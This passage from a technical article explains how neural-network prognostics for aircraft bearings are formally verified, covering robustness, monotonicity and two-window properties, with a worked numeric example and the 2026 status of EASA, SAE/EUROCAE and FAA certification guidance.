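|f(X′) − f(X)| ≤ ε  for every X′ with |X′ᵢ − Xᵢ| ≤ δᵢ if i is in S, and X′ᵢ = Xᵢ otherwise

The set S contains 2 to 16 entries, and the permitted change is between 5 and 40 percent. Monotonicity means that more wear must not lead to a longer predicted life:

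f(X′) ≤ f(X)  for every X′ that equals X except that a wear indicator is higher, by up to a stated shift

Here the shifts are between 5 and 20 percent. Because f(X) is a known number for a recorded window, both are ordinary conditions on the output of one network. The third kind, "if-then", requires a plausible answer for a whole range of inputs:

if lᵢ ≤ Xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i, then a ≤ f(X) ≤ b

The third kind is necessary because a network can satisfy the other two without being accurate. For example, a network that always predicts 500 hours is stable and never violates monotonicity.

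Aviation engineers use "stability" for what most verification papers call local robustness, and Müller and colleagues list the first property under that name. This is unrelated to the stability that Lyapunov functions are used to prove. "Monotonicity" can describe how the estimate depends on the indicator, but Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) note in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* that it can also describe an indicator's own sequence of values within a window.

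### From all windows to the recorded ones

Ideally, stability and monotonicity would hold for every window a bearing can produce. Kirov and colleagues at Collins replace this global requirement with local ones around the windows in a test dataset. They combine abstract interpretation, a way of computing over-approximations, with a simulation that searches for counterexamples.

In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), successful tools typically took between 2 and 37 seconds to prove a single property of the public networks. Some of the properties are false, and for those, successful tools typically found a counterexample in between 1 and 25 seconds.

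Verification takes little computation here partly because the queries are limited in scope. A stability query changes at most 16 entries and holds the rest fixed, whereas real sensor noise affects every reading in the window. EASA names scalability as the main open problem and calls for more research on models with many inputs.

It is also unclear how far the local proofs apply to other windows. Kirov and colleagues leave to future work both the evidence that their reduction is adequate and a mathematical bound on what it misses. Like proofs around labelled images, the local proofs do not cover inputs far from the recorded ones, such as windows from a bearing that wears unusually.

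### When the predicted life goes up

A bearing that has 100 hours left now should have 99 left after another hour of use. None of the three properties compares the estimates for two successive windows.

If the wear indicators never fell, monotonicity could guarantee that the estimate never rises as the window moves forward, because each place in the table would receive a value at least as high as the one it held before. The network would have to be monotone everywhere, for shifts of any size and in all entries at once. But noise sometimes makes measured indicators fall. A local proof also compares altered windows only with the recorded one, so if one altered window has higher indicators than another, it could still get a higher estimate.

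A small example shows what noise can do. Suppose a window contains three hourly readings a, b and c of one wear indicator, whose true value rises by 1 every hour. The estimator is a single ReLU neuron:

f(a, b, c) = ReLU(200 − (a + b + c)/3)

Suppose the true values over four hours are 99, 100, 101 and 102. Without noise, the first three give an estimate of 100 hours and the last three give 99, and both are exactly right. If each reading is wrong by up to 3, the average of three readings is wrong by at most 3, so every estimate is within 3 hours of the truth. The estimator is monotone everywhere, and it is stable because changing all the readings by up to 3 changes the output by at most 3.

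Suppose the sensor reports 102, 100, 101 and 99:

f(102, 100, 101) = 99  and  f(100, 101, 99) = 100

The true remaining life falls from 100 to 99 hours while the estimate rises from 99 to 100, so each estimate is wrong by only one hour.

The rise can be larger. Consider a second estimator that uses only the newest reading, g(a, b, c) = ReLU(201 − c). It is also exact without noise, monotone everywhere, and within 3 hours of the truth under the same noise. If the third reading is 104 instead of 101 and the fourth is 99 instead of 102, its estimate jumps from 97 to 102 hours. In general, if every estimate is within ε of the truth and the true life L falls by one hour, the rise is at most

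(L − 1 + ε) − (L − ε) = 2ε − 1

For ε = 3 this is 5 hours, which g reaches. The limit for f is 1 hour, because successive windows share two of their three readings and only the difference between the new reading and the dropped one matters. The same stability and monotonicity proofs hold for both estimators, so we can't use those proofs to distinguish them.

A specification for two successive windows can:

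f(x₂, x₃, x₄) − f(x₁, x₂, x₃) ≤ r  for every allowed sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄

where a sequence is allowed if each reading is within 3 of a true value that rises by 1 per step. The first estimator satisfies this for r = 1 and the second only for r = 5. An ordinary verifier can check it by joining two copies of the network that share the overlapping readings. For the Collins networks, this would mean 11,000 to 56,000 neurons. The verifier would also have to keep track of the shared readings, or its bounds would treat the two windows as unrelated.

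Because the network has no memory, a proof that covers every allowed pair of successive windows applies at every step, as long as the readings stay within the assumed noise. This makes it easier to extend in time than a proof about a recurrent network or a closed loop. However, it limits only how much the estimate can rise in one step, and several small rises can add up.

Engineers can also prevent rises outside the network, by reporting

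Rₜ = min( f(Xₜ), Rₜ₋₁ − 1 )

This number falls by at least one hour every hour. It also stays within ε of the truth if all the network's estimates do, because subtracting the elapsed hours from an earlier estimate doesn't change its error. With the second estimator, the reported life would go from 97 to 96 hours, while the true life goes from 100 to 99.

The rule makes the reported life pessimistic because it keeps the lowest estimate so far. If the network once underestimates the life by 50 hours, the reported life stays 50 hours too low until someone resets it. The rule also assumes that the bearing ages by one hour per hour, which isn't true if a mechanic replaces the lubricant or the aircraft starts flying gentler missions. Another option is to build the constraint into the learned predictor. Lemmens et al. compare several ways of doing this and find both advantages and limitations.

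### What a proof is worth as evidence

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has a 2011 supplement, DO-333, that describes how developers can use formal proofs to meet some of the standard's objectives. Neural networks fit DO-178C badly. In conventional software, developers trace each part of the code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that individual weights don't correspond to requirements, and that tests can easily exercise an entire network without detecting unintended behaviour.

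EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of objectives for the data, the training and the trained model. According to Cofer, who worked on the subject at Collins, ForMuLA proposes formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for some of these objectives. A means of compliance is one way for an applicant to show that a design meets an objective, and others may also be acceptable. In its summary, EASA lists stability, robustness and intended behaviour among the things formal methods can assess together with statistical methods, which also cover data quality. It adds that the report does not recommend specific methods or tools.

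These objectives concern the trained model, which is one component. A stability proof for the bearing network would count towards them, but maintenance planning also depends on the sensors, how the indicators are calculated and how staff use the estimate.

Cofer suggested two places to start. The first is functions whose failure would have only minor effects. For these, black-box testing of the network might be enough, along with some information about the training data and operating conditions. The second is simple networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. He thought these could qualify even for the most critical functions if the applicant uses formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data to justify the absence of unintended behaviour. Networks that process images would not yet qualify. The bearing network has too many inputs for the second group,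 so its best chance is the first, as long as its estimate is used only for maintenance. Collins also envisages using such estimates in flight to tell pilots about the condition of components, and a regulator might consider a failure there more serious.

For a whole system, Cofer relies partly on run-time assurance. His example is a Boeing network that plans how to avoid other aircraft. A verifier proved that the network always turns away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but the analysis also showed that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A demonstration therefore used a monitor that predicts where the network's plan would lead, compares it with a backup planner's plan and selects one of the two.

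### Rules and standards in October 2026

No regulator has final rules for machine learning, though EASA has moved furthest. Its AI Concept Paper, to which ForMuLA refers, is guidance, not law. Issue 2 covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds advanced automation (Level 3) and techniques such as reinforcement learning. Under this guidance, applicants may use formal methods to support claims about a trained model, but they don't have to.

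EASA is developing binding rules separately. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025, setting general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, again for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. The role of formal methods in the rules will not be settled until EASA adopts a final text. The agency can draw on MLEAP, a research project by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis that assessed methods for showing that data are representative and that models generalise and are robust. MLEAP used ForMuLA as one of its inputs.

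The industry standard is also late. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked on it jointly since 2019, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. They opened a draft for public comment in August 2025 and planned at the time to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft in October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting reports, including one on use cases, should follow by the end of June 2027.

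The draft covers formal methods, and an episode of EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* video series discusses them. The draft probably offers them as an option, since Cofer, a member of the committee, presented them in 2023 as one of several kinds of evidence. In his outline of the standard at that time, developers had to show that the trained model generalises, is stable and is robust, and then that the software on the aircraft preserves these properties. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not be enough for the second step, because the deployed network rounds. A different standard, ARP4761A/ED-135A, covers the safety of the complete system, and the same episode explains how the two standards connect.

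The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants to learn from individual projects before it standardises, whereas EASA writes general guidance before it approves the first applications. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance* is a plan, so it neither requires formal methods nor approves them as sufficient evidence for a component or a system. An applicant who wants credit for a proof has to settle this with the FAA for that project, usually through an issue paper, in which the agency records how the applicant will resolve an open certification question.
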